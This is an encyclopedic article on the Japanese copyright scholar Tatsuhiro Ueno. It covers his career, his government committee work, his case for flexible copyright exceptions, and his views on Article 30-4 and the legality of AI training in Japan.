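# Tatsuhiro Ueno: Japanese copyright scholar at Waseda University

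## Who is Tatsuhiro Ueno, and how did a law professor come to advise the Japanese government?

Tatsuhiro Ueno (上野達弘) is a Japanese law professor at Waseda University in Tokyo. Ueno works on intellectual property, mainly copyright, and has sat on committees that advise the Japanese government on copyright reform since 2004.

Outside Japan, Ueno's name comes up mostly in arguments about AI training. Japanese law has a copyright exception (a provision that permits a use of a work without the owner's permission) for text and data mining (TDM), the computer analysis of many works or much data to extract patterns. AI training counts as TDM. In *生成ＡＩと情報解析規定*, a set of lecture slides from early 2024, Ueno dates the first Japanese version of the exception to 2009 and describes it as the earliest in the world. Foreign lawyers can read Ueno in English on how the exception works and why Japan adopted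 it. Ueno lists "The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes", published in the journal *GRUR International* in 2021, first among the English publications. By then Ueno had given talks in Geneva, Cracow and Frankfurt with titles about whether Japan's exception could be a model for Europe. Ueno also described Japan as a "paradise for machine learning" in the title of a talk in Jakarta in February 2020.

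### From Kyoto to Waseda

Ueno studied law at Kyoto University, graduated in 1994 and took a master's degree there. Ueno then did doctoral coursework until 1999, leaving with the credits but without a doctorate, a common way into a Japanese law faculty at the time. Two of Ueno's later concerns already appear in an article from that year, which deals with the alteration of works and the author's moral rights and draws on German law for a way to balance the interests involved.

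After working as a research fellow, Ueno became a lecturer at Seijo University in 2001 and an associate professor at Rikkyo University in 2004, both private universities in Tokyo. He moved to Waseda as a full professor in April 2013.

Sources disagree on when Ueno became a full professor at Rikkyo. *著作権法における権利の在り方* (2015), a lecture notice from Japan's Copyright Research and Information Center, gives 2011. *UENO Tatsuhiro*, an entry in the National Institute of Informatics' database of grant holders, lists him as an associate professor until 2010 and as a professor from 2009, so the two ranks overlap. The database takes these affiliations from past grant records, and Waseda University's *UENO, Tatsuhiro*, a staff profile last updated in October 2025, has a new Rikkyo entry for 2011. The 2011 date is therefore more likely.

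The other, smaller discrepancy is over when Ueno was a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law in Munich. The short biographies, including the one in Ueno's own slides, say 2010, while Waseda lists September 2009 to March 2011. The biographies probably give only one year of a longer stay. Ueno returned to Munich from April 2019 to March 2020, this time at the Ludwig Maximilian University.

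Waseda University's *学生が、より説得力のあるディベートを行えるように自動収録システムで録画した映像の活用を推奨*, a piece about recording equipment in lecture rooms, describes Ueno's seminar, in which students argue for the plaintiff and defendant in real intellectual property cases while their classmates judge. Ueno had kept audio recordings of about ten years of these debates, partly for students who could not believe they had lost.

### How the Council turns discussion into bills

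Most of Ueno's government work has been for the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the office in charge of copyright. The Council's Copyright Subdivision has subcommittees, and a small working team may consider a subject before the subcommittee does.

Many members of the Copyright Subdivision (文化審議会著作権分科会) represent particular interests. Its January 2012 roster includes people from the associations of newspapers, commercial broadcasters, book publishers and record companies, and from a housewives' federation, as well as a manga artist, a photographer and law professors. The Agency presumably keeps inviting professors because they don't answer to a trade association and can explain how a proposed wording would affect the rest of the Act.

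The reform of the library exceptions in 2020 and 2021 is a good example of the route, and Ueno took part in it. Libraries had closed during the pandemic, and readers could not get at material that the law let them consult only on the premises. 全公図's *著作権法における図書館関係の権利制限規定の見直しについての動向*, a report to Japan's association of public libraries, gives the dates:

- On 28 May 2020 the government's annual intellectual property plan put the library exceptions on the agenda.
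- A working team started in August. It heard librarians, rights holders, publishers and researchers, and reported on 13 November.
- The Legal Subcommittee, the body above it, settled an interim text on 4 December, took public comments until 21 December and finished its report on 15 January 2021.
- The Copyright Subdivision adopted the final report on 3 February.
- The Cabinet approved a bill on 5 March, and the upper house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it into law on 26 May.

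Ueno was a member of both the working team and the Legal Subcommittee, so he dealt with the same proposal at two levels. The committees only made recommendations, while the Cabinet decided what bill to send to the Diet, and the Diet made the law. Committee membership alone does not make Ueno an author of that amendment or any other.

Some committee work never leads to a bill. The "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" of March 2024, which Ueno also worked on as a member of the Legal Subcommittee, is non-binding guidance. According to Ueno's slides, members saw an outline in November 2023 and a draft in December, then commented on two revisions, with two days for the second. The public could then comment from 23 January to 12 February 2024. Because so many people contributed to the text, a sentence in it can't be assumed to be Ueno's own view unless Ueno has defended it elsewhere in signed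 work.

### Two decades of committee work

Waseda's profile has about forty entries for government committees, panels and working teams, some of which overlap. The dates here are Waseda's.

Ueno's longest membership was on the Council's international subcommittee, from April 2004 to March 2023. He also chaired a working team on a proposed broadcasting treaty until March 2025, then stayed on as an ordinary member.

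Ueno was also working on domestic reform by 2008, as a member of a subcommittee on the protection and use of past works (until 2009) and of its working team on co-ownership (until 2008). In April 2009 Ueno joined the subcommittee for legal issues, then sat on its renamed successors until March 2021 and again from July 2022 to March 2024, the period of the AI guidance. Smaller groups dealt with parody, court remedies and licence contracts. Ueno was a member of the parent body, the Copyright Subdivision, only from June 2022 to March 2024. Membership lists don't show how much a member speaks, but a grant report in KAKEN, the public database of Japanese research grants, describes Ueno as an active participant in the debate over the 2012 amendment of the Copyright Act. Grant holders write these reports themselves, so the description is probably somewhat generous.

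The membership that matters most for the later argument about AI is probably Ueno's place on the working team on "new needs", from October 2015 to March 2017. The team considered how far Japan should loosen its copyright exceptions. Ueno had been calling for a more open approach in print since 2007, so that position was already known when Ueno joined. From September 2016 Ueno was also in a group that studied what effects looser exceptions would have. The Diet amended the exceptions in 2018.

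Ueno has also advised the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, a Cabinet body that plans policy across ministries. Ueno sat on its panel on intellectual property in the digital age until 2008, on panels about new kinds of information goods between 2015 and 2017, on a panel about online piracy in 2018, and on a panel about intellectual property rights in the age of AI from October 2023. Ueno was also vice-chair of a council on legal problems in the metaverse, the shared virtual spaces where people meet and trade as avatars.

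In August 2025, Ueno received his most recent appointment, to a working team on the legal system under the Council's Policy Subcommittee. Waseda listed the appointment as current that October.

### Present offices

Ueno holds three other posts, and the evidence that they are still current in late 2026 is uneven. It is strongest for the directorship of Waseda's Institute of Comparative Law, which dates from 1958 and had 107 research staff from the university's own faculty in April 2026. Ueno became director in September 2024 and signed the institute's welcome message, *From the Director* (Ueno, 2026), as its 22nd director on 15 April 2026.

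The second post is at the Research Center for the Legal System of Intellectual Property (RCLIP), which RCLIP's *Our Mission* traces to a government programme for centres of excellence in 2004. Suzuki (2023), in *Greetings as a new member of RCLIP*, reported that Ueno was taking over as director from Ryu Takabayashi and wanted to run the centre more jointly than before. The directorship does now seem to be shared. Suzuki himself began as a deputy director, but RCLIP's *Masabumi Suzuki* lists him as co-director, and RCLIP's 2024 news refers to "Directors Suzuki, Ueno, and Rademacher". "Co-director" is therefore the more accurate title for Ueno too.

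The third post grew out of the library reform. The amendment lets certain libraries e-mail parts of works to their users, provided that the rights holders are compensated, according to *図書館関係の権利制限規定の見直し* (2021), a summary from JEPA, Japan's electronic publishing association. Under the education ministry's handbook, *公立図書館における図書館資料のメール送信等のサービス 事務処理手引書* (MEXT, 2024), public libraries are to arrange payment to a single designated body, the Society for Administration of Remuneration for Public Transmission by Libraries or Similar Facilities (SARLIB). Ueno became its president in November 2022. That month SARLIB consulted the libraries' representatives about its rates, which the Agency approved on 29 March 2023, according to 全公図 (2023). The latest confirmation that Ueno is still president is a Waseda listing from October 2025.

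Ueno's homepage lists lectures scheduled into July 2027, including one in Madrid on AI training and the limits of text and data mining.

### The law in outline

Many Japanese law students first know Ueno from 著作権法入門 ("Introduction to Copyright Law"), a textbook he wrote with Ryo Shimanami and Hisayoshi Yokoyama. The first edition came out in 2009 and the fourth in 2024. Readers need some of what such a book teaches to follow Ueno's arguments.

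Copyright protects expression but not ideas. A novelist owns the sentences of a detective story but not the idea of a murder in a locked room, and a painter can't claim a style. Protection starts when the work is created, without registration. *大学図書館と著作権* (Murai, 2023), a set of lecture slides for university librarians, describes copyright as a bundle of separate rights, each covering one kind of act, such as reproduction, performance, transmission to the public or adaptation. Anyone who does one of these acts without permission or an applicable exception risks an injunction, damages and in some cases prosecution.

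Reproduction includes copying a work into a computer, and the dispute about AI training starts from this point. A developer who downloads a million pictures to train a model has reproduced a million works, even if no one looks at the files and the model never produces anything that resembles them. Reading a book, by contrast, requires no permission because it is not one of the acts that copyright restricts.

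When an owner complains that a later work copies an earlier one, two further requirements apply. The later work must share the earlier one's original expression (similarity), and its maker must have drawn on the earlier work (dependence). Two composers who independently write the same tune do not infringe each other's rights. A composer who knew the earlier song well but took only its mood does not infringe either. Generative AI makes dependence harder to judge, because a user may get a picture close to one they have never heard of but that was in the model's training data.

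Moral rights are separate from economic rights and protect the author's personal tie to the work. They let the author decide whether to publish it, be named as its author, and object to changes. An author who sells the copyright keeps the moral rights, so a buyer who owns every economic right in a song may still need the songwriter's consent to alter it.

The Japanese Act lists its exceptions to copyright one by one, each with its own conditions: copying for private use, quotation, copying in libraries, use in schools, TDM and many more. American law also has a list, but it adds fair use, an open standard that lets a court excuse a use that no legislator thought of. Japan has no fair use clause, so if a new technology involves copying that no listed exception covers, the copying infringes, even where it does the owner no harm. The legislature then has to add an exception to permit it. Adding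 the one for library e-mails, which hardly anyone thought far-reaching, took a year from the government's plan to the vote in the Diet, and the provision did not come into force until June 2023, two years later.

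## Why did Ueno want more flexible copyright exceptions, and what did Japan adopt?

On 19 September 2007, Ueno gave a lecture on what should happen when useful copying fits none of the exceptions listed in Japan's Copyright Act. The text, *著作権法における権利制限規定の再検討* ("Rethinking the Limitations of Rights in the Copyright Act"), came out that December, and the *AIPPI Journal* published an English version in 2009. Ueno had first planned to speak about quotation, but Yoshiyuki Tamura of Hokkaido University had lectured to the same group on that subject in March and taken a bolder position than Ueno's. While looking for another subject, Ueno noticed that problems he had studied separately all came from courts and commentators reading exceptions very narrowly.

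### A comma in Article 1

The narrow reading started from Article 1, which sets out the Act's purpose. In the English translation on the government's Japanese Law Translation site, the Act protects authors' rights "while according attention to the fair exploitation" of works. Most Japanese lawyers treated protection as the rule and every limit on it as an exception, so they read the limits strictly. Ueno quotes a textbook by Hiroshi Saitô as the clearest statement of this view. When the Diet was considering the Act in 1969, authors complained that the words about fair exploitation weakened their protection. Kenji Adachi, the deputy head of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, replied that the comma after those words marked them as secondary. The protests reportedly died down, though Ueno wonders how much difference a comma can make.

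Ueno accepts that lawyers should read true exceptions strictly, but denies that limits on copyright are true exceptions. He argues that authors' rights and users' freedoms both derive from basic rights in the constitution. The constitution has no express rule for conflicts between the two, so the Copyright Act and its interpreters must weigh them, and neither has priority by default. His practical reason is that only publishers, broadcasters and similar firms could once copy and broadcast works, but now anyone can do so at home, so the same prohibitions restrain far more people. Heremans (2021), in *Reconsidering the Need for a Parody Exception in the Japanese Copyright Act*, uses the 2009 English version of this argument against Saitô's reading.

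The constitutional argument removes a presumption in favour of authors, but it doesn't show that Japan needs a new clause. Judges could stop reading the existing exceptions strictly without any change to the list. Ueno himself says that reading the provisions as worded would help a good deal.

Ueno gives many examples of the results of reading the exceptions strictly, most of them from the commentary of Moriyuki Kato, one of the Act's drafters. Kato thought the exception for private copying did not allow people to build up a home library of recorded television programmes, although it sets no limit on quantity. Libraries may copy part of a work for a reader, which Kato took to mean half at most. Each haiku is a separate work, so on his reading a library could copy only the first or last half of the poem. The exception for private copying also covers translation, so someone may translate a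 German book into a notebook at home, but translating it aloud infringes because the exception doesn't apply when no copy is made.

Ueno admits that no court would reach that last result. He worries more that lawyers have to keep telling clients that harmless acts are technically illegal, and that the clients then decide against those acts.

### The calligraphy in the lighting catalogue

When such cases did reach court, judges often ruled for the defendant, but on different grounds. A haiku poet sued after a magazine corrected a submitted poem before printing it. The Tokyo District Court found in 1997 that the poet had tacitly agreed to the change, while the High Court reached the same result a year later by relying on a custom of correcting submissions. In 1996 the District Court rejected a cartoonist's complaint about altered drawings as an abuse of rights. In 2001 it held that a painting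 on the side of a city bus was "permanently installed" outdoors, like a statue in a park, so a picture book could include a photograph of it. Ueno has few objections to these outcomes, but nobody could predict which ground a court would choose or which facts would then matter.

The Lighting Catalog case, which the Tokyo High Court decided in February 2002, shows the difficulty. A catalogue of light fittings included a photograph in which a piece of calligraphy, the characters for snow, moon and flowers, appeared small in the background. No exception covered this use, but the court avoided finding infringement by considering what a viewer could perceive. The originality of calligraphy lies in features such as the tone of the ink and the force of the brush, since anyone may write the characters themselves. A viewer could hardly make out these features at the size printed in the catalogue, so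 the court held that the photograph did not use the protected expression.

Ueno doubts that this reasoning would work for a painting, which usually keeps its composition and colours when a photograph shrinks it, so the same harmless use might infringe. The reasoning is also too generous, because the user's purpose doesn't affect the result. If the small image contains no protected expression, anyone could cut it out of the catalogue and put it on key rings or sell it as phone wallpaper. Kato would also have excused a picture that happened to hang behind a person in an interview, but thought it was different if the photographer deliberately focused on the picture, a distinction that has no place in the High Court's test.

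A general clause would let the court base its decision on the facts that probably influenced it anyway. The calligraphy was small and in the background, the catalogue was meant to sell lamps, and the photograph was unlikely to lose the calligrapher a sale. Someone selling key rings with the calligraphy on them would not qualify under the same criteria, since the calligraphy would be what customers paid for. Ueno wanted to know what judges actually weighed in such cases, and hoped to ask Judge Toshiaki Iimura at a symposium in May 2008. Iimura had written both the bus judgment and the first-instance judgment about the catalogue.

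The Tokyo High Court tried to create an open defence in 1976, when it excused a parody photomontage as fair use, but scholars criticised the judgment and the Supreme Court overturned it in 1980. Ueno agrees that judges shouldn't read such a defence into an Act that lists its exceptions, so it would have to come from legislation.

### A clause at the end of the list

Ueno proposed a "general saving clause", a new Article 49-2 that would follow all the listed exceptions. The 2007 draft would allow uses beyond those permitted by Articles 30 to 49 if they were justified (or, in an alternative wording, unavoidable) in light of criteria to be listed in the clause. It would not allow uses that unreasonably prejudiced the copyright owner's interests. Ueno left the criteria blank, but suggested the nature of the work and the purpose and manner of the use, and pointed to American fair use for others.

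American law puts fair use in section 107, before its specific exceptions. Ueno thought a clause in that position would meet resistance in Japan because it might suggest that the Act limited copyright as a general rule. His proposal put the clause at the end of the list of exceptions, where it would cover only uses that the list had missed and that were comparable to those already on it. The proposal's criteria would also constrain judges more than a bare permission for "fair" use would. Section 107 also lists factors for the court to consider (the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market), so the proposal differs from American law more in the clause's position than in its criteria.

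Article 20(2) of the Act already had this structure. It limits the author's right to object to changes by listing three permitted kinds of alteration, followed by a fourth item for other unavoidable ones. After the lecture, Ueno found that Nobuhiro Nakayama, who opposed importing fair use, had also suggested a "small general clause" as a compromise in a textbook published the same year. Nakayama modeled it on the Civil Code's list of grounds for divorce, which also ends with an open-ended item.

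Saitô had objected that American judges developed fair use case by case, and that this method doesn't suit a country whose lawyers start from statutes. Ueno does not dispute the history, but he answers that a clause with written criteria at the end of a list is familiar in Japanese statutes, and that the Civil Code has general clauses on public policy and torts.

Others worried that a general clause would make the law uncertain. Ueno replied that the law was already uncertain, as the haiku case shows, and that with a general clause everyone would at least know which facts matter. Such a clause has to be somewhat vague because it exists for cases that no precise rule foresaw. Each precise rule also invites the inference that whatever it leaves out is forbidden. For example, in 2006 the Diet allowed repairers to back up the contents of a mobile phone, but the Agency read this as not covering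 customers who simply wanted a newer phone.

The reply about uncertainty is convincing for disputes that reach a judge, but less so for a company that wants to know today whether its service is legal. Article 20(2) is also a mixed precedent, because by Ueno's own account no court expressly applied its open item until 1993, more than twenty years after the Diet passed the Act. A saving clause could have gone unused in the same way unless judges also stopped reading exceptions strictly.

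The treaties pose another difficulty because they allow exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The proviso deals with the last condition, but Ueno did not yet address whether an open clause can count as a "special case."

### From 2009 to 2018

At first, the legislature kept adding specific exceptions. The 2009 amendment introduced the text and data mining (TDM) exception, former Article 47-7, which covered both commercial and non-commercial analysis. The amendment also permitted copying by search engines and the pictures that sellers show in online auctions, both of which Ueno had discussed in 2007.

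In the same year, the government called for a general clause in its intellectual property plan, under the name "Japanese-style fair use". Ueno had used that phrase in the subtitle of the lecture because, he said, he hoped it would sound catchy. Other scholars had argued for an American-style clause in print by 2005, so the shared phrase doesn't show that the plan came from Ueno.

The official history is in a question-and-answer paper by the Agency for Cultural Affairs (2019), *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*. In January 2011 the Copyright Subdivision recommended exceptions for three kinds of use that do owners no particular harm: incidental uses, uses on the way to a lawful use, and uses in which nobody enjoys the work's expression. The Diet turned this into four narrow provisions in 2012:

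- Article 30-2 covered works that get into a photograph or recording by accident.
- Article 30-3 covered internal use while someone considers whether to seek a licence, such as a mock-up of merchandise with a cartoon character.
- Article 30-4 covered tests for developing recording technology and the like.
- Article 47-9 covered copies that a computer makes in preparing to deliver information online.

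Article 30-2 dealt with the problem in the Lighting Catalog case, but it applied only if the photographer could not easily have kept the other work out of the picture. Someone who arranges a scene for a catalogue can often take the calligraphy down, so even that case might not have qualified.

In a January 2014 supplement to their textbook, Shimanami, Ueno and Yokoyama dismissed the four provisions as covering trifles that common sense already allowed. The committees had asked for concrete cases that needed a general clause, and then wrote an exception for each case they agreed on. The three scholars objected that a general clause is for cases nobody can identify in advance, so asking for examples can never show that one is needed.

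By 2016 the government hoped for new industries built on big data and AI, and companies wanted exceptions that would not go out of date. But the Copyright Subdivision's report of April 2017 rejected a clause like American fair use. According to the Agency, the Subdivision reasoned that few companies would rely on an open clause, because most Japanese companies obey the law carefully, dislike lawsuits and prefer clear rules to flexible ones. It expected that people who understood copyright poorly would rely on the clause wrongly, and that owners would often lose money by suing them, because Japan has no statutory damages (sums fixed by law that an owner can claim without proving a loss). The Subdivision also thought that the Diet should decide which uses to permit and that criminal offences need clear limits. Ueno's reply to Saitô, who had argued from legal tradition, doesn't answer this reasoning,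 which is mostly a prediction about how people would behave.

The Subdivision instead proposed basing flexibility on the harm to copyright owners. Uses that normally do owners no harm would get very flexible provisions, uses that do slight harm would get fairly flexible ones, and the Diet would more closely define any exception that served a public policy. The Diet passed the bill in May 2018, and most of it, including the new provisions, came into force on 1 January 2019.

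Articles 30-4 and 47-4 cover harmless uses. Article 47-4 permits copies that help a computer run smoothly or keep it working. Article 47-5 allows uses that cause slight harm, such as a book search or plagiarism detection service showing a small part of a work with its results.

### The wording of Article 30-4

Under the main clause of Article 30-4, anyone may use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses or to let others enjoy them. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, describes this as less general than fair use but more adaptable than the older exceptions. Three examples follow the main clause:

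1. tests for developing or applying technology;
2. data analysis, which means extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of many works or much data;
3. processing by a computer without anyone perceiving the work's expression.

A use that fits none of the listed examples can still qualify under the main clause. The proviso excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the kind and purpose of the work and the manner of the use.

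Older literature may use "Article 30-4" to mean the 2012 provision, which differs from the current one. The 2012 provision covered only the testing of technology, which is now the first example in Article 30-4. TDM was in Article 47-7 until the 2018 amendment made it the second example. *A General Clause on Copyright Limitations in Civil Law Countries* (2021), Ueno's chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, uses the old numbers in its summary, written in the Latin style, so "Article 30quater" there means the 2012 provision.

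The Agency justifies Article 30-4 on the ground that people pay for a work to satisfy an intellectual or emotional want, so copying it for another reason doesn't take that kind of sale from the owner. Courts are to judge the user's aim from outward circumstances as well as from what the user claims. A company that copies paintings to test a printer isn't trying to enjoy them, but one that invites a large audience to a film can't rely on the exception by claiming to be developing images that move people more. Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* identifies AI training that aims at both enjoyment and another purpose as a major point of contention.

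### How far the statute met the proposal

Like the clause Ueno sketched, Article 30-4 of the 2018 reform combines an open standard with specific examples, and its proviso is nearly the same as the one in the 2007 draft. The similar wording is weak evidence that Ueno influenced the reform, because the exception for schools had long used the same formula, which also follows the treaties. The Agency traces the reform to industry demands and government plans, and Ueno was one of many committee members.

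Ueno's saving clause would have let a court consider any justified use, whatever its aim, while Article 30-4 covers only uses that are not aimed at enjoying the work. Parodies are made to be enjoyed, so Article 30-4 does not cover them, and Heremans pointed out in 2021 that Japan still had no exception for parody. Ueno had also mentioned the Wayback Machine, an American archive of old web pages, as something Japan might want its law to support. Its visitors read whole pages, which looks like enjoyment and is more than the small part that Article 47-5 allows. Ueno's clause would have allowed a Japanese court to permit parody and the archive, but would not have required it to.

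Ueno saw flexible and specific exceptions as compatible. In the Cambridge chapter, he calls specific exceptions and their continual revision indispensable to Japanese copyright law, much as he had in 2007.

In talks abroad, Ueno had asked whether Article 30-4 could be a model for Europe. In his 2021 article, *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, he cautiously writes that the provision and the theory behind it "might have implications" elsewhere. The comparison with Europe is natural because most civil law countries also list their exceptions one by one. Ueno adds that some European scholars have independently reached a similar theory. They hold that copyright covers only the use of a work "as a work", and some of them would exclude text and data mining from copyright altogether.

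In 2007, Ueno wanted courts to weigh authors' rights against users' freedoms. Under the theory in the 2021 article, however, there is nothing to weigh when a use has no enjoyment purpose, because such a use does not deprive the owner of a chance to be paid and so falls outside the inherent scope of copyright. This makes the main clause of Article 30-4 easier to defend but the proviso harder to explain, since a use that does not affect the owner's interests could hardly prejudice them unreasonably.

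## Why does Ueno defend AI training without permission, and where does Ueno see its limits?

Ueno has urged AI developers to use Japan's TDM exception since 2016. In August 2017 he gave a talk on AI and copyright at a workshop in Melbourne, and that September he published a column, "Machine-Learning Paradise" (機械学習パラダイス), on RCLIP's website. In *人工知能による“発明”と“創作”*, a yearbook article from the same year, Ueno admits that the drafters of the 2009 exception did not have machine learning in mind, but thinks the wording covers it. On his reading, a developer could copy all of Hayao Miyazaki's films or Akira Toriyama's manga to build an AI that makes new works in the same style. Even a foreign company working for profit could do this, including with Disney's films. Ueno writes that he always mentions the provision in talks abroad and invites the audience to develop AI in Japan.

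Practising lawyers adopted the phrase. STORIA's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, a law firm's guide to the 2018 reform, credits the phrase to Ueno and advises developers to come to Japan physically, because copying is governed by the law of the place where it happens.

### Four features, and a reason of principle

The fullest account of Ueno's position in English is *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, which the Japan Office of the World Intellectual Property Organization published in February 2026. It translates a Japanese article from 2024, so it gives Ueno's views as of that year. Ueno finds the Japanese exception broader than others in four ways:

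- Anyone may rely on it for any purpose, including profit. British law permits only non-commercial research.
- Copyright owners cannot opt out, as they can in the EU when the analysis is commercial.
- It permits any kind of act, so a company may pass a training set on to others as well as copy works for itself.
- The developer does not need lawful access to the works. Of the five jurisdictions that Ueno's 2024 slides compare, only Japan goes this far.

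The slides also mention that Japan is less generous than some countries in that it does not forbid owners to override the exception by contract or technical barriers. A developer who accepts a website's terms of use and then breaks a ban on scraping may therefore face a contract claim, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Chambers adds that developers who knowingly collect from pirate sites are more likely to be liable if their model later produces infringing output.

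Ueno's argument for inviting developers to Japan was economic, but he also makes a legal one. The slides give three justifications for a TDM exception. The EU justifies its exception by the innovation it supports, and some scholars appeal to a fundamental right to research, which the law has to balance against copyright. Ueno considers Japanese law closest to the third, the theory in his 2021 article that non-enjoyment uses fall outside the scope of copyright. He compares this to trade mark law, under which using a registered mark does not infringe if the use doesn't indicate where goods come from.

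On this view, the exception can be justified without proof that AI is beneficial. But the argument rests on the premise that copyright exists to pay authors when people read, watch or listen to their work. Ueno leaves open whether that premise is self-evident and whether technology might change it.

Ueno also insists that the exception covers training but does not excuse infringing output. He made this point in the *Nikkei* newspaper on 26 February 2024, under a headline that called for separate responses to "generation" and "training". He hopes developers will find technical ways to block unlawful output, which would leave training free. Two days later, Keisō Shobō published *AI and Copyright* (AIと著作権), which Ueno edited with Koji Okumura. It includes a chapter by Yasuyuki Echi, a Kyoto University professor who disagrees with Ueno about the limits of the exception.

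### Training a model to reproduce pictures

By then the Legal Subcommittee had almost finished the General Understanding. The Agency for Cultural Affairs wanted to address public concern without waiting for court decisions, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. The subcommittee met seven times from July 2023 to February 2024, and the public submitted 24,938 comments, 73 of them from organisations. Ueno calls the General Understanding a significant achievement, but says repeated rewording made parts of it hard to understand.

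Suppose a firm further trains an image model on one illustrator's work so that customers can generate the illustrator's pictures or recognisable parts of them. This is data analysis, which Article 30-4 lists as an example of non-enjoyment use. Under the General Understanding, however, the exception doesn't apply if the firm also has an enjoyment purpose, as it does here because it wants people to look at the illustrator's original expression. Unless another exception applies, copying the pictures for training infringes copyright, and the illustrator can seek an injunction before the firm sells anything.

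Echi thinks data analysis always counts as non-enjoyment use, because the Act lists it as an example. If developers still had to prove they had no enjoyment purpose, the list would be pointless. The pictures also go into a machine, and people see the results only later, at the separate generation stage. Makiko Takabe took a similar view at a meeting of the Copyright Subdivision four days after the guidance came out. Echi would still stop the firm in this example, but under the proviso.

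Ueno defends the guidance by pointing to Article 47-5, which lets a small part of a work appear with the results of data analysis and permits the copying needed to prepare for this. Ueno infers that this article alone governs training meant to output the works. The inference is reasonable, since the rule on preparation would otherwise add little for AI training. But it also makes the example in Article 30-4 less useful, so the wording alone probably won't settle the dispute.

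Gai Matsushita, a lawyer in Tokyo, would permit even more than Ueno. Matsushita (2025), in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について* ("Application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning"), argues that even training meant to reproduce works should be lawful. Training produces a set of numbers that nobody can view as a picture, and often a different person generates the pictures later. If infringing pictures appear, the illustrator can sue the developer for its part in making them. Matsushita concedes that courts might not always treat a developer as the infringer, and that a claim at the training stage lets an owner act sooner. Losing that earlier claim is a serious drawback for an illustrator whose pictures may spread online within hours.

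Under the guidance, a court must infer the firm's purpose from the evidence. An overlap between output and training data is not normally enough to show an enjoyment purpose, but the draft of December 2023 treated frequent overlaps as a possible sign of one. On 2 January 2024 Ueno objected in writing that companies would feel obliged to prevent frequent overlaps to keep the exception. The subcommittee then inserted "remarkably" before "frequently". Even remarkably frequent overlaps are only one factor, so the change gives some protection to developers of general models that sometimes repeat well-known works. Matsushita doubts that the test adds much, because a copyright owner would rely on nearly the same facts to hold the developer liable for the output.

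### Training a model to imitate a style

If the firm wants only new pictures in the illustrator's style, those pictures do not infringe as long as they share nothing but style with the originals. The illustrator may still lose commissions to the model, and only the proviso on unreasonable prejudice could block the training.

The subcommittee's main view was that the proviso doesn't apply here. It added that "a certain number" of opinions held that the proviso could apply if AI output replaced demand for a particular creator. According to Ueno, this is the only place where the subcommittee put a minority opinion in the main text instead of a footnote.

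Echi had argued for the minority's position before generative AI became popular. Echi (2020), in *AI生成物・機械学習と著作権法*, imagines a company that copies every Disney film to build an AI that makes Disney-style films. Echi agrees with Ueno that this was lawful before the 2018 amendment, when the proviso excluded only databases made for analysis. The amendment replaced those words with the general test of unreasonable prejudice. A government official told the Diet that this test depends on whether a use conflicts with the market for a work or harms a potential future market. Disney-style films would compete with Disney's, and if they copied only the style, Disney could do nothing about them once they were released. In the 2024 book, Echi says outright that the proviso covers training on all or much of one owner's work to produce competing material in the same style.

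Toshiya Kaneko also thinks the proviso can apply. As Matsushita quotes it, Kaneko's test covers non-enjoyment uses that are especially likely to lead to people enjoying the work itself, with a large effect on its sales. This test is narrower than Echi's, and a model that imitated only the illustrator's style might not meet it.

Ueno has three arguments against applying the proviso to style. The first is that losing sales to imitators of a style doesn't harm an interest that copyright protects, so it can hardly prejudice the owner's interests "unreasonably". The problem with this argument, as with Ueno's general theory, is that it would leave the proviso with little to cover besides databases. Matsushita agrees with Ueno about style but accepts that the proviso takes account of interests that copyright would not otherwise protect.

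The second argument is stronger. Lawyers agree that Article 30-4 lets programmers copy software to find out how it works. If a programmer then writes a rival product that uses the same unprotected algorithms, the original may lose sales. Ueno asks whether the proviso would then make the copying unlawful. Echi would have to accept that result or explain why the law should protect illustrators, but not software companies, from this kind of competition.

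Ueno's last argument is a prediction that applying the proviso would discourage companies from developing specialised models. Ueno offers no evidence of how large the effect would be.

They also disagree about the legislative history. When the Diet passed the 2018 amendment, an upper house committee resolved that uses covered by the old exceptions should remain covered. Ueno concludes that copying for computer analysis still loses the exception only if it involves a database made for analysis, while the proviso may apply more broadly to newly permitted acts, such as distributing works. Echi doubts that a court would adopt such a complicated reading based on the legislative purpose, since the proviso doesn't mention databases. But Echi admits that the same official told the Diet that the basic approach had not changed. The parliamentary record therefore partly supports both of them.

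Even on Ueno's view, the firm can't defend itself just by saying that it wants only the style. Under the guidance, further training on a small amount of data may show an enjoyment purpose if the output strongly reflects the works' original expression, even if the firm didn't plan to reproduce them. This could apply to training on a single illustrator's work, since an illustrator may have published only a few hundred pictures. The firm is safe only if its model learns the style without also reproducing characters or compositions.

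### Databases made for analysis

Everyone accepts that the proviso protects databases sold in a form ready for analysis. The subcommittee had more trouble with websites. It considered a publisher that shows articles on its site and also sells access to an organised database of them. A developer may lose the exception if, to avoid paying, it copies so many articles that the result reproduces the database's original expression. A developer may also lose it by getting around a publisher's block on AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to copy articles in bulk, if the publisher's past conduct suggests that it plans to sell such a database.

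Ueno reads these examples narrowly. The publisher must have a database work, which requires creativity in selecting or arranging the information, and must have organised it for analysis. Licensing an ordinary archive of articles for text and data mining is not enough. The developer must also have taken the creative part of the selection, such as the editors' choice of which events to cover.

Even then, the developer infringes only the copyright in the database, so a freelance journalist with an article in the archive gains no claim from the proviso. The text the subcommittee considered at its last meeting did not make this clear. After repeated comments from Ueno, the subcommittee added the phrase "in relation to the relevant database work".

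At the fifth meeting Ueno also warned against applying the proviso merely because owners already sell licences for a use. Otherwise owners could escape the exception by offering a licence, and Japan would in effect have an opt-out. Matsushita would let the proviso apply if analysis had objectively become an ordinary use of a certain kind of work, but thinks this would be hard to show.

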